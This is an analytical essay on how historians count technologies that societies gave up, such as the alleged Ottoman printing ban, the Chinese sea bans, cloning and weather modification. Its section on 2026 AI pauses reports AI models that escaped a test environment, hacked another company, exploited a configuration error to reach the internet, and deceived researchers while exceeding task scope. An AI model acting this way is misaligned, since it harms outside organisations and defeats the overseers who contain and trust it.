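According to the usual story, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in the 1480s, his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, and it lasted until 1727. History of Information's *Sultan Bayezid II Prohibits Turks from Printing* presents the first decree as fact and dates it to 1484, while other accounts say 1485. Sandberg, who doubts the story, dates the supposed ban from 1423 to 1727, so it would have begun some twenty years before Gutenberg introduced movable type to Europe.

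Various sources mention four Ottoman bans on printing, but Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, found evidence of only two decrees about printing, and neither was a ban. Blair (2023) retraces the search in a *contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz*. One decree, from 1727, allowed İbrahim Müteferrika to print books in Istanbul. The other, from 1588, protected European booksellers, whom Leber (2025), in *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople*, identifies as two Italian brothers who were importing printed books in Arabic, Ottoman and Persian.

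Schwartz traced the citations back to a French book of 1584 by André Thevet, who wrote that Bayezid and Selim had forbidden their people to use printed books on pain of death. Thevet gave no evidence and knew no Arabic. A century later Count Marsigli, who had been a prisoner among Ottoman soldiers and spoke their language, denied that there was a ban, though he noted that people commonly believed in one. In the late eighteenth century an official of the French royal library cited a manuscript as his source for the decree of 1515. Nobody has identified the manuscript, and Schwartz suspected that the information came from Thevet.

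As in Japan, the story suited more than one group. Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023) quotes Schwartz's conclusion, which traces the story to European scholars who wanted to explain what they saw as Ottoman inadequacy. A history of religious opposition to printing was also useful to nineteenth-century Ottoman historians, who wanted to limit the influence of religion. In the twentieth century, the claim gained authority when Bernard Lewis, a leading historian of the Middle East, endorsed it.

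Archives lose documents, so the lack of a surviving decree does not prove that no sultan issued one. But other evidence counts against a general ban. Sabev (2025), in *The Müteferrika Press*, notes that Jewish printers were working in the empire by the late fifteenth century and that Armenian and Greek printers followed. The 2025 article *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* describes tax receipts in Arabic script printed from blocks in the 1690s. They may be forgeries, but if officials ordered them, the state was using printing for its own paperwork decades before 1727.

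Muslims took up printing in Arabic script late, and the reasons are still in dispute. Titleman, in *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History*, lists the explanations scholars have offered, including decrees, opposition from scribes, a lack of buyers and the difficulty of printing Arabic. Demand seems to have been weak. Pektaş (2015), in *The beginnings of printing in the Ottoman capital*, says that European printers struggled to sell Arabic books because they neglected the quality of the lettering, which readers valued almost as much as the text. Müteferrika did not start a boom even with the sultan's permission, and Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, says that Turkish and Arabic printing in the Ottoman Empire really began in the nineteenth century.

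One restriction is well documented. Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, describes the religious ruling that let Müteferrika print but excluded books on Islamic law, theology and scripture. The ruling also appointed religious scholars to check his texts, and such scholars ran the press at various times after his death. The evidence supports a limit on certain kinds of book rather than the famous total ban. Printing was also long delayed, but this may have had more to do with demand for books than with the sultans.

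If no sultan banned printing, neither side of the argument can use the Ottoman ban as evidence. Suleyman and Bhaskar use it as an example of containment failing, while Sandberg has often heard it cited as a ban that worked.

### The Chinese sea bans

The third case differs from the Ottoman one because the policy certainly existed. According to Sandberg, people who cite it usually mean a series of bans between 1371 and 1727, under which Chinese governments prohibited overseas trade and moved people inland from the coast. The story appeals to people looking for examples of restraint because China had excellent ships and seems to have chosen to give up seafaring.

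Sandberg calls the content, length and effect of the bans highly debatable. They were meant to stop pirates and rebels, but they also served the court's interest in controlling trade with states that paid it tribute. Their aims and severity changed from one dynasty to the next, so it is misleading to treat them as a single decision lasting 356 years. The admiral Zheng He led enormous state fleets as far as East Africa between 1405 and 1433, well within the supposed period of abstention.

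The remaining bans restricted who could trade, travel and live by the sea. They may have held back Chinese shipbuilding, but as a side effect of policy on trade and security, not through a decision to give up a technology. To include them in F, a compiler would have to find a particular kind of ship that someone wanted to build and an official who decided against it.

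## How the definition of "forgone" changes the count

Two compilers can agree on every fact about a case and still disagree about whether the technology was forgone. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in 1987, while other countries went on running reactors. A compiler who counts a technology as forgone if any country has turned it down will put nuclear power in F, while one who counts it only if humanity as a whole has turned it down will put it in B. They will get different rates, though neither has made a mistake.

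Most such disagreements come from five choices: who has to abstain, at what stage, for how long, for what motive and how completely. Even with only two options each, these choices would allow 32 definitions.

### The five choices

A compiler can count a technology as forgone if one actor declined it, or only if every actor did. The gap between the two resulting rates grows with the number of actors. Suppose ten countries could each build a weapon, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back. A compiler who counts countries will find a rate of about 90%, but the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Sandberg expects any large group to contain some outliers. He Jiankui was one in gene editing. He edited human embryos that became children, without state oversight.

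Projects also stop at different stages. Maas counts a decision not to deploy a technology as restraint, so his list can include radiological weapons, which states built and tested. A decision not to deploy an engineered virus would not remove the danger, because the virus could escape from the laboratory that made it. Sandberg observes that bans affect research and commercial products more than the technologies themselves, because researchers usually work in the open and need funding, and businesses avoid lawsuits. A rate based on commercial products therefore probably overstates the chance of preventing a technology from existing at all.

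The third choice is how long the restraint has to last. By Sandberg's dates, Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949. A compiler who requires 50 years of abstention will count this 63-year ban, and one who requires permanent abstention will not. But nobody can confirm that a restraint is permanent, since any restraint still in force could later end.

Canada's ban also owed much to lobbying by the dairy industry rather than to caution. The entertainment industry secured restrictions on digital audio tape players to stop consumers making high-quality copies of recordings. Both cases show that a government can hold a product back, but they are poor evidence that concern about harm can lead it to do so.

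Finally, a compiler has to decide how many exceptions to allow. A 1996 American law barred federal funding for research that destroys or harms human embryos, but private companies continued the work and some states paid for it, so the federal government abstained but the country as a whole did not. Sandberg concludes that none of the bans he surveyed was watertight, so a compiler who required complete abstention would count none of them as successful.

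### A wide definition and a narrow one

Maas's survey and the AI Impacts project differ mainly over motive. Maas counts technologies forgone for any cause, while AI Impacts counts only those forgone because of concern about harm to others. The decision-maker need not share that concern, so a case can qualify when a company gives in to protesters whose fears it considers baseless.

The wide definition is useful for estimating how often an expected technology fails to arrive on time, and the narrow one for estimating how often concern for other people outweighs a strong incentive. The narrow definition excludes projects that ended because of cost or bureaucratic rivalry, although ending them may protect the public just as well.

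A motive can be hard to establish even when both compilers look at the same case. Project Excalibur was an American plan to shoot down missiles with a laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Maas lists it among the weapons that the United States gave up because of risks and treaty commitments. AI Impacts, which had not investigated the case, lists it separately from the temptations that actors resisted out of concern for others.

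### Twelve cases under five definitions

The five definitions below combine the choices in different ways:

- Wide: someone delayed, declined or abandoned the technology, for any reason. This is the scope of Maas's survey.
- Open-ended: at least one actor decided not to develop or deploy the technology and set no end date. This is close to Maas's definition of restraint.
- For others: an actor gave up substantial value because of possible harm to others. This is the AI Impacts definition.
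- Unused: nobody anywhere has used the technology for at least the past 25 years.
- Unbuilt: nobody anywhere has ever made a working example.

The table applies them to twelve cases. A question mark means that a reasonable compiler could choose the opposite answer.

| Case | Wide | Open-ended | For others | Unused | Unbuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | yes | yes | no? | yes | yes |
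| Heritable genome editing | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| GM crops in the EU | yes | yes? | yes? | no | no |
| Nuclear power in Italy | yes | yes | yes? | no | no |
| Blinding laser weapons | yes | yes | yes? | yes? | no? |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | yes | yes | no? | yes | yes? |
| Radiological weapons | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Teller's ten-gigaton bomb | yes | yes? | no? | yes | yes |
| Weather modification as a weapon | yes | yes | no? | yes | no |
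| Reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth | yes | no? | yes | yes? | yes |
| OGAS, the Soviet computer network | yes | yes | no | no? | no? |
| Mechanised sawmills in England | yes | no? | no | no | no |
| Count | 12 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Lowest and highest defensible count | 12 | 8–12 | 2–9 | 5–8 | 3–6 |

Changing only the definition reduces the count from twelve to four. If these were the only candidates among 100 tempting technologies, R would be 12% under the wide definition and 4% under the strictest one. The twelve cases are not a random sample, so the table can't be used to estimate the true rate. No case counts under all five definitions. Only blinding lasers and the reflection of sunlight count both as given up for the sake of others and as unused by anyone, and in each case at least one of those two classifications is doubtful.

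The "for others" column has the widest range, because a compiler has to establish both that an actor was tempted and why the actor held back. Cloning gets a doubtful "no" because there may have been little demand for it, and weather modification gets a doubtful "no" because armies found it unreliable. Maas attributes the end of nuclear-powered aircraft to both risk and cost, and does not say why Teller's bomb was never built. Italian voters may have feared for their own safety and not only for that of others, as may European consumers in the case of GM crops.

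Blinding lasers are a doubtful case under three definitions of "forgone". An international protocol banned their use in 1995, and the Red Cross praised governments for acting while production and proliferation appeared imminent. Sandberg notes that overall interest in the weapons seems low, so it is questionable whether anyone was tempted by them. He also says that other weapons meant to dazzle people may partly circumvent the protocol. If those weapons count as blinding lasers, the technology does not qualify as unused. Whether anyone has built a blinding laser depends on how complete a prototype must be to count. The same question arises for nuclear-powered aircraft, since test aircraft carried working reactors that did not power them.

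It can also be unclear what the actor decided. The EU restricted GM crops and strongly limited their spread, but did not eliminate them. The Harvard team suspended one balloon flight, but no authority permanently ruled out cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. It is also uncertain how long that restraint has lasted. AI Impacts gives two starting dates, 1974, when someone proposed the idea, and 2006, when scientists broke a taboo on discussing it, and only the earlier date makes the restraint more than 25 years old. English investors avoided sawmills because they wrongly thought the law prohibited them, which a compiler could call a decision or a misunderstanding. The Soviet design for OGAS was never built, but computer networks were, so the classification depends on which of the two the case covers.

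### When coders agree on the definition

Even with a precise definition, researchers can disagree about how to code a case, as a long dispute about military deterrence shows. Deterrence succeeds when a threat persuades a state not to attack, so researchers who study it, like those who study restraint, have to explain why something did not happen. In *What Makes Deterrence Work?*, Huth and Russett tested a model on 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which one state tried to protect another from attack. They later revised the set to 58 cases and counted 34 successes (59%).

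*Deterrence* (Lebow and Stein, 1990) reviewed the same cases and objected to most of the codings. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon, 2002) reports that Lebow and Stein accepted only ten cases as real attempts at deterrence, of which at most two (20%) were successes. The two teams agreed on what deterrence was but disagreed about how to tell whether a state had seriously meant to attack, or whether its opponent had seriously meant to defend.

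Huth and Russett went by what states said and did, such as making threats and moving troops. Lebow and Stein thought troop movements could serve many purposes, so they wanted evidence of intentions, especially from documents. Huth and Russett (1990), in *Testing Deterrence Theory*, replied that some cases have no such documents. They also wanted coding rules that researchers could set without reference to the outcome. A compiler of forgone technologies faces the same choice when deciding whether a firm was serious about building a product it had announced.

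Some of the disputes were about how long deterrence had to last, or how complete it had to be, to count as a success. For one week in 1967, Egypt appeared to deter Israel from attacking Syria. Lebow and Stein allowed that this might be a short-lived success, while Huth and Russett thought it too short to count. In 1970, Syrian forces entered Jordan and then stopped after Israeli threats. Huth and Russett coded this as successful deterrence because the deaths from the intervention stayed below their threshold of 200 to 250. Lebow and Stein did not consider it deterrence, because the attack had already begun and the threats made Syria halt it.

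The Munich crisis of 1938 shows how the choice of event to study affects whether a case counts as a success. Hitler refrained from an all-out attack on Czechoslovakia, partly because Britain and France might have fought, but they let him take the Sudetenland. Huth and Russett coded the case as a failure. Lebow and Stein first called it a partial success and later a failure. Fearon points out that deterrence succeeded if it was meant to prevent an attack, and failed if it was meant to prevent the occupation of the Sudetenland.

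Fearon argues that a selection effect, rather than careless coding, explains much of the gap between 59% and 20%. A state that expects strong resistance will start a crisis only if it badly wants what it is after. Crises with the most credible defenders therefore tend to involve the most determined attackers, and threats fail more often in them. Lebow and Stein removed the cases in which the threats were not very credible, which left a larger share of these hard cases, so a lower success rate was to be expected. Fearon found some support in Huth and Russett's data. Deterrence failed more often when the defender was allied with the threatened state or close to it, although both made the defender more likely to fight. Trade between the defender and the threatened state did not fit the pattern, since more trade made the defender more likely to fight but went with more successful deterrence.

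Something similar could happen to a list of technologies. Suppose the person compiling it includes only cases where a firm clearly intended to build a product despite expected opposition. The list will then leave out firms that foresaw a refusal and never applied, and keep the most determined firms, which are also the hardest to stop. The measured rate of restraint will therefore be lower than the rate among all firms that were tempted to build.

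A later article, *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, added compromise as a category between success and failure and compiled a new set of cases from 1895 to 1985. A middle category would also suit GM crops in the EU, since neither "forgone" nor "built" describes them well. Compilers would then face fewer forced choices, but they would still have to decide how much a partial restraint adds to F.

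### The 2026 AI pauses

OpenAI's decisions in the second half of 2026 are a good test of these definitions because they are recent and fairly well documented. In July, AI models that the company was testing escaped from a controlled environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused only some aspects of training, and that in mid-August smaller-scale training was continuing while the largest planned runs remained on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the paused work included some training of Astra, the company's most advanced model. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, but on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

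OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the company halted both training and evaluation of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* says the company intends to train its most advanced models without internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate.

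The company also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks in internal tests. Two other models of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, came out on 29 September and 26 October, according to OpenAI's list of releases. *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after scrapping its predecessor.

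Under the wide definition, both pauses count as delays, the cancelled model as an abandoned technology, and the ban on internet access as a restriction. Under the open-ended definition, neither pause counts, because OpenAI stopped to improve its security and then resumed. The internet ban could count, since it has a condition for ending but no date. GPT-6.1 Astra counts if the case is that particular model, but not if the case is an improved version of Astra, which the company delayed by only a few weeks.

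The motives are harder to code. The immediate harm from the July incident fell on Hugging Face and other outside organisations, which fits the AI Impacts definition. But a company whose models hack other businesses also risks losing customers and damaging its reputation. Bloomberg quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users about its work. The first is a safety concern, and the second is at least partly about product quality. It is also unclear whether OpenAI gave up anything substantial, since it had a replacement on the market within two months.

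None of these episodes counts under the unused or unbuilt definition. GPT-6.1 Astra existed, and the industry as a whole did not stop. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with its main rival, Anthropic, which had just insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. The episodes are evidence that a leading company will interrupt its own work, but they do not show that companies will jointly forgo a technology.

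Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's decision in August may have been the first time a leading AI company committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risks. Anthropic had earlier promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but it weakened that commitment in February. A promise to stop under some future condition is not yet restraint, so a compiler should not record the promise as a case of forgoing a technology, or its withdrawal as the end of one.

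The count also depends on when it is made. Someone counting on 30 September would have found OpenAI's most advanced training suspended and GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled. Seven weeks later, training had resumed and a newer Astra model was available.

### Estimating how long restraints last

On 30 September the training pause was a censored case, meaning it had not yet ended, so nobody knew its full length. All three cases that AI Impacts had investigated by 2023 are also censored, since it lists each as continuing "to Present".

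Censored cases make average lengths misleading. Suppose a compiler has followed ten restraints from the beginning. Four ended, after 10, 20, 30 and 40 years, and the other six have each lasted 50 years so far. The four that ended lasted 25 years on average, but this figure leaves out the six longest. Counting those six as if they ended today raises the average to 40 years, which is still too low because some or all of them will continue.

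Statisticians avoid this problem by estimating a hazard, which here is the chance that a restraint still in force will end within the next year:

h = restraints that ended / years of observation

The ten restraints add up to 400 case-years of observation, so h = 4/400, or 1% a year. A censored case adds its years to the bottom of the fraction and nothing to the top. If the hazard is constant, the chance that a restraint lasts at least t years is

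S(t) = e^(−ht)

For 50 years this is e^(−0.5), or 61%. The average restraint lasts 1/h, or 100 years, which is four times the average for the four restraints that ended.

With only four endings, a standard 95% confidence interval for the hazard runs from about 0.3% to 2.6% a year, so the chance of lasting 50 years could be anywhere from 87% to 28%. The AI Impacts cases are even less informative. By 2023 they amounted to between 78 and 157 case-years, depending on the choice among the listed starting dates, and none had ended. The estimated hazard is therefore zero, but with so little data an actual hazard of 2% a year would not be surprising.

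The calculation also assumes that the compiler would have noticed any of the ten restraints even if it had ended early. But compilers often learn of a restraint because it has already lasted a long time. The years before it was listed then carry no information about the hazard, because a restraint that ended in those years would never have been listed. If 200 of the 400 case-years came before the cases were listed, and all four endings came after, the hazard is 4/200, or 2% a year, and the chance of lasting 50 years falls from 61% to 37%.

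The definition also affects the hazard. Including OpenAI's two pauses, of 14 and 11 days, with the ten restraints adds two endings but less than a tenth of a year of observation. This raises the hazard from 1% to 1.5% and lowers the chance of lasting 50 years to 47%, even though nothing about the original ten has changed. A pause to fix security problems and a treaty against a weapon probably have very different hazards, so a single figure doesn't describe either of them.

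A list of restraints in force today has a different bias. It overrepresents long restraints, because they are in force on more days. Suppose that every year one restraint begins that will last a year and another begins that will last 50. Half of all restraints are short, but at any moment one short restraint and 50 long ones are in force, so 98% of those on the list are long. Someone who treats the list as typical will expect almost any new restraint to last for decades.

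The same thing happens with a constant hazard. If the hazard is 1% a year, the average restraint lasts 100 years. But if restraints have been starting at a steady rate for a very long time, those in force today will last 200 years on average from beginning to end. The list also omits every restraint that has already ended, so it undercounts how often anyone has held back and makes the typical restraint look more durable than it is.

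A constant hazard is a strong assumption. The hazard may fall as a ban becomes accepted and its opponents turn to other things. It may also rise as the technology becomes cheaper, and Sandberg says that technological ends have generally become easier to achieve over time, and the ability to achieve them more widespread. Ten cases are too few to tell these patterns apart, but the patterns lead to very different forecasts over centuries.

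### Whether every restraint eventually ends

In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the technological completion conjecture, a forecast for the very long run. As Sandberg quotes it, the conjecture is that humanity will obtain all important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. If that means people will eventually build and use every important technology, then all important restraints are temporary, and R for permanent restraint would be zero however many delays historians found.

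Sandberg supports the idea with inventions that waited a long time. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew centuries before helicopters. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991, although the manufacturing precision of his day would probably have been enough. J. B. S. Haldane discussed using genetic engineering to improve human health in 1923, long before anyone attempted it. These examples show that a long delay need not be permanent, but they cannot show what share of old ideas are eventually carried out, because all of these were.

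One objection to the conjecture is that humanity can't build everything, because it has finite time and resources and the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts. Sandberg accepts this but calls it uninteresting. The conjecture concerns significant capabilities, and many machines can provide the same capability. For example, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors can all serve as the switches in a computer, so a society could give up one of them for ever and still have computers. Particular technologies can therefore remain forgone even if the conjecture is true.

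What counts as obtaining a capability is also somewhat unclear. Sandberg includes being able to achieve something "if needed or desired". On this reading, a civilisation that knew how to make a terrible weapon but never made one would satisfy the conjecture, and its restraint could last indefinitely. He adds that the desire may belong to one person or a small group rather than the whole civilisation. The main obstacle to permanent restraint is therefore the number of people who could act alone. That number is smaller for nuclear weapons, which need rare materials and expensive facilities, than for anything that people could make with ordinary equipment.

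Other critics could appeal to path dependence, the tendency of early choices to shape what people develop later. If an industry commits itself to one design, rival designs may lose the money and expertise they need. Sandberg takes the conjecture to deny that such effects last forever, and notes that studies of path dependence mostly cover short periods. So those studies can't refute a claim about the whole future. Little else can refute it either, because the conjecture sets no deadline. If a capability is still missing, defenders of the conjecture can say that somebody will obtain it later, or that it was not important.

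With any constant hazard above zero, S(t) approaches zero, so every restraint eventually ends. But if the hazard falls fast enough, some restraints never end. Suppose it starts at 10% a year and halves every ten years. The total hazard over all future time is then 0.1 × 10/ln 2, or about 1.44, and the chance that the restraint never ends is e^(−1.44), or 24%. Most such restraints fail, and most of the failures come in the first decade or two. To rule out permanent restraint, a defender of the conjecture has to argue that the hazard never falls this quickly for anything important.

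Sandberg thinks the danger from world-ending technologies is a good reason to try to prevent the conjecture from coming true, and he proposes developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against. A temporary restraint can be enough for that purpose. If a defence will take 20 years to develop and the restraint has a 1% chance of ending each year, it has an 82% chance of lasting until the defence is ready.

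## Judging whether an unbuilt technology was feasible and wanted

Under any definition of "forgone", a technology belongs in F only if it was feasible and tempting. If nobody built it, nobody found out whether it would work or whether anyone would pay for it, so a compiler has to infer both and can err in either direction.

Suppose a government cancels a ray gun that its engineers have failed for years to make work, and announces that it acted out of concern for civilians. Someone compiling a list of forgone technologies who believes the announcement will wrongly record the cancellation as restraint. If the gun would have worked and the concern was real, a compiler may make the opposite mistake decades later, concluding from the absence of ray guns that the idea was never any good and recording it as a technical failure.

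Maas warns about the second mistake. He writes that when a state turns down an important technology because of risks, cost or moral objections, people often assume that the technology was never viable, and that the state would have raced for it if it had seen any chance of success.

That assumption makes the reasoning circular. Suppose half of all tempting proposals are feasible, nobody builds the infeasible ones, and people forgo a share R of the feasible ones. The chance that an unbuilt technology was feasible is then

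P(feasible | not built) = 0.5R / (0.5R + 0.5) = R / (1 + R)

If R is 50%, the chance is 33%, but if R is 5%, it is just under 5%. Someone who starts out believing that restraint is rare will therefore dismiss nearly every unbuilt technology as a dead end, and so will find very little restraint. A technology's absence is evidence against its feasibility, but the strength of that evidence depends on the rate the compiler is trying to estimate, so the compiler needs other evidence as well.

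### Hindsight bias

Once people know how something turned out, they also tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 in three experiments, reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003).

In the first experiment, students in Israel read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Each description came with four possible outcomes. One group did not learn what had happened. The other four groups each read that a different outcome had occurred, so three of them had false information. All the students then estimated the probability of each outcome.

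For each of 24 outcomes, Fischhoff compared the estimates of students told that it had happened with those of students told no outcome. The first group thought the outcome more likely in all 24 cases, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In one sample, students who knew no outcome gave the British a 34% chance of victory, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57%. Being told an outcome also changed which facts students thought were important. Those who believed the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after early defeats.

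In the second experiment, 80 students read an outcome and had to answer as if they did not know it, but they still rated it 9.2 points higher. In the third, 94 students had to guess how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered, and the difference was 8.7 points. A compiler trying to work out what engineers or officials could have expected faces much the same task as these 94 students.

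Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, found the bias in 890 participants. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* gives the average effect as 0.60 standard deviations, and its *On the psychology of experimental surprises* gives 0.40 for the same team's repeat, with 608 participants, of a related 1977 experiment. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, and only a small effect of 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. FORRT lists a second failure, from 2024, but it may be the same study, since both combined the experiment with questions about symptoms of depression. The bias is probably real, but its size varies too much for a compiler to correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points.

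Hindsight can distort a judgment of feasibility in either direction. A technology that never appeared looks infeasible, while one that succeeded a century later may look as if it could have succeeded from the start.

### Early electric cars

In 1900, gasoline, electric and steam cars were equal contenders in the American car industry, but within a decade gasoline cars dominated it. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars to culture, writing that buyers came to see gasoline cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. A commenter on an online forum called this deeply implausible and asked whether electric cars had lost because batteries could not match the combustion engine until recent advances in lithium-ion cells. Another commenter replied that culture and technology are hard to separate in this case, since electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made shorter journeys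 and didn't need hand cranking.

The dispute over early electric cars is about how they compared with gasoline cars, not whether they worked. The IEEE History Center (2025) says that Detroit Electric built 13,000 electric cars between 1907 and 1939, and that Thomas Edison and John D. Rockefeller Jr. both drove one.

The commenter is right that early batteries were poor by modern standards. Isegoria's *Better Batteries, Same Range* quotes 10 to 15 watt-hours per kilogram in the early 1900s, 20 to 40 around 1910, and about 140 for a Nissan's lithium-ion battery a century later. But buyers in 1905 compared electric cars with the gasoline cars of 1905, so the later improvement doesn't show that batteries were the reason electric cars lost out.

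Taalbi and Nielsen (2021), in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, offer a third explanation, using data on more than 36,000 American car models from 1895 to 1942. They write in Scientific American that electric cars cost more than gasoline cars, but not relative to their performance, and that limited access to electricity held electric cars back. Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, reports Taalbi and Nielsen's estimate that electric cars might have reached 68 to 79% of the market if the grid had developed twenty years earlier.

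This is the best evidence of the three, but it does not completely rule out the battery as a cause of the electric car's failure. The study's average range of about 90 miles is for the 1910s, when gasoline cars had already won, and the weaker batteries of 1900 would not have taken most cars as far. Henry Ford and Edison later tried to develop an affordable electric car. According to the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, they failed because the battery was too heavy and expensive to compete. Both men wanted the project to succeed, so their failure is more informative than a critic's opinion would be. Buyers' tastes may have mattered too, but they partly depended on range. De Decker (2010), in *The status quo of electric cars*, says the oil industry took advantage of the limited range of electric cars to promote gasoline cars as machines for adventure and freedom.

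Sales records from the time could help separate these explanations. If electric cars sold well wherever people could charge them at home, the grid was probably the main obstacle. If people in those places still preferred gasoline cars at a similar price, dealers' reports and customers' letters might show whether buyers cared more about range or image.

None of the three explanations involves restraint. Even if Maas is right about taste, people chose the car they preferred, and nobody decided that society should do without electric cars. Companies built and sold electric cars, so a compiler whose definition requires a decision to hold back should put them in B.

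### Military weather modification

A 1977 convention prohibits the hostile use of weather modification if the effects would be widespread, long-lasting or severe. Maas credits treaties with ending the Vietnam War's weather control programmes, in which American aircraft seeded clouds to produce rain. Sandberg calls the technology limited and unreliable, and notes that militarily useful weather modification has still not been achieved.

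The flights ended in 1972, five years before the convention, so the convention cannot have directly caused them to end. Public criticism or the prospect of a treaty may have contributed. States can also ban a weapon more easily if it does not work, since they give up little. They may still be showing some restraint if they expect further research could make it work.

For the same reason, Sandberg's observation about the present can't establish whether the technology was feasible. A ban removes much of the incentive to do research. If the convention led armies to stop working on weather modification in the 1970s, it might be unreliable today for lack of research, even if it could have been made useful.

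The most helpful documents would be military evaluations from before the flights became public, especially any that compared rainfall in seeded and unseeded areas. Budget requests would also help. The case looks like restraint if commanders thought the flights worked and asked for more but diplomats or politicians overruled them, and like a dead end if commanders had already lost interest. Civilian cloud seeding provides a later check because the convention allows peaceful uses. If civilian operators still can't reliably produce heavy rain after decades of practice, armies probably gave up very little.

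### Human reproductive cloning

After scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, most countries condemned or banned human cloning. Sandberg thinks the restriction has succeeded simply because demand is very low. If so, human cloning resembles Grace's machine for spreading caviar on roads and does not belong in F.

But Sandberg gives no figures for demand, which might be low for several reasons. Most people may not want to raise a genetic copy of themselves or of someone else. Others might want to, but consider the procedure too dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and few prospective parents would accept that success rate. The bans and public condemnation may also have discouraged people who would otherwise have been interested. If they did, anyone who measures demand afterwards will underestimate how tempting cloning would have been without them.

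A compiler could look for patient enquiries to fertility clinics and company business plans from the months between the announcement and the first bans. Surveys of infertile couples would be more useful if the couples were asked about a safe procedure as well as the existing one, since the difference in their answers would show how much of their reluctance was due to danger. A compiler could also look for clinics in countries without a ban, where one would have had good reason to open if many people wanted cloning and it was reasonably safe. Finding none would be consistent with Sandberg's explanation, but also with the procedure still being too dangerous to sell.

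### What three technologies could have been worth

Cloning is a doubtful case because people may not have wanted it much. AI Impacts looked for cases where the gains would have been very large, and its researcher Jeffrey Heninger estimated the value forgone in three of them.

In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger estimates that injecting particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight, a form of geoengineering, would directly cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year. He puts the worldwide benefits at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, mostly from avoided climate damage. Indirect costs, such as lower output from solar panels, might come to $100 billion a year or less. These figures may be too favourable. In *It's Not the Climate, Stupid*, McLaren argues that geoengineering research relies largely on idealised models, which assume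 that a benevolent planner would run the whole scheme and so produce far too optimistic projections. Outdoor experiments could reduce the uncertainty, but opponents have prevented them, partly on the ground that nobody has shown the technology to be safe.

A companion study, also titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), covers nuclear power. Heninger imagines the United States getting 20% of its electricity from nuclear plants instead of coal, under rules that make the plants cheaper to build. If each of those roughly 800 million megawatt-hours a year cost $20 less to produce, the saving would be $16 billion a year. The switch would also avoid about $30 billion a year in climate damage and 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. The direct saving would almost disappear if the plants replaced natural gas instead, and Heninger says the costs of nuclear power are highly disputed.

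His figures for Europe are smaller. Closing half of Germany's reactors added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 deaths a year, against a benefit of $0.2 billion from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents. For Italy, he derives a cost of €1.8 billion a year from a statement by a government that wanted to bring nuclear power back.

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them. AI Impacts (2023) estimates that such trials could have made Covid-19 vaccines available two months earlier. Other researchers had estimated that the pandemic cost the United States $10 trillion to $22 trillion in total. If the pandemic's losses are spread evenly over 25 months, having vaccines two months earlier would have saved $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion and about 100,000 lives. A second method, which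 compares deaths before and after vaccination began, gives only 20,000 lives saved.

Other writers disagree about whether the trials would have helped. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a separate estimate that the trials would have sped up licensing by one to eight months. Gavi's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19* reports that some experts thought the trials were unnecessary, because the disease was so common that companies could quickly run ordinary trials with tens of thousands of people.

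### Who would have gained

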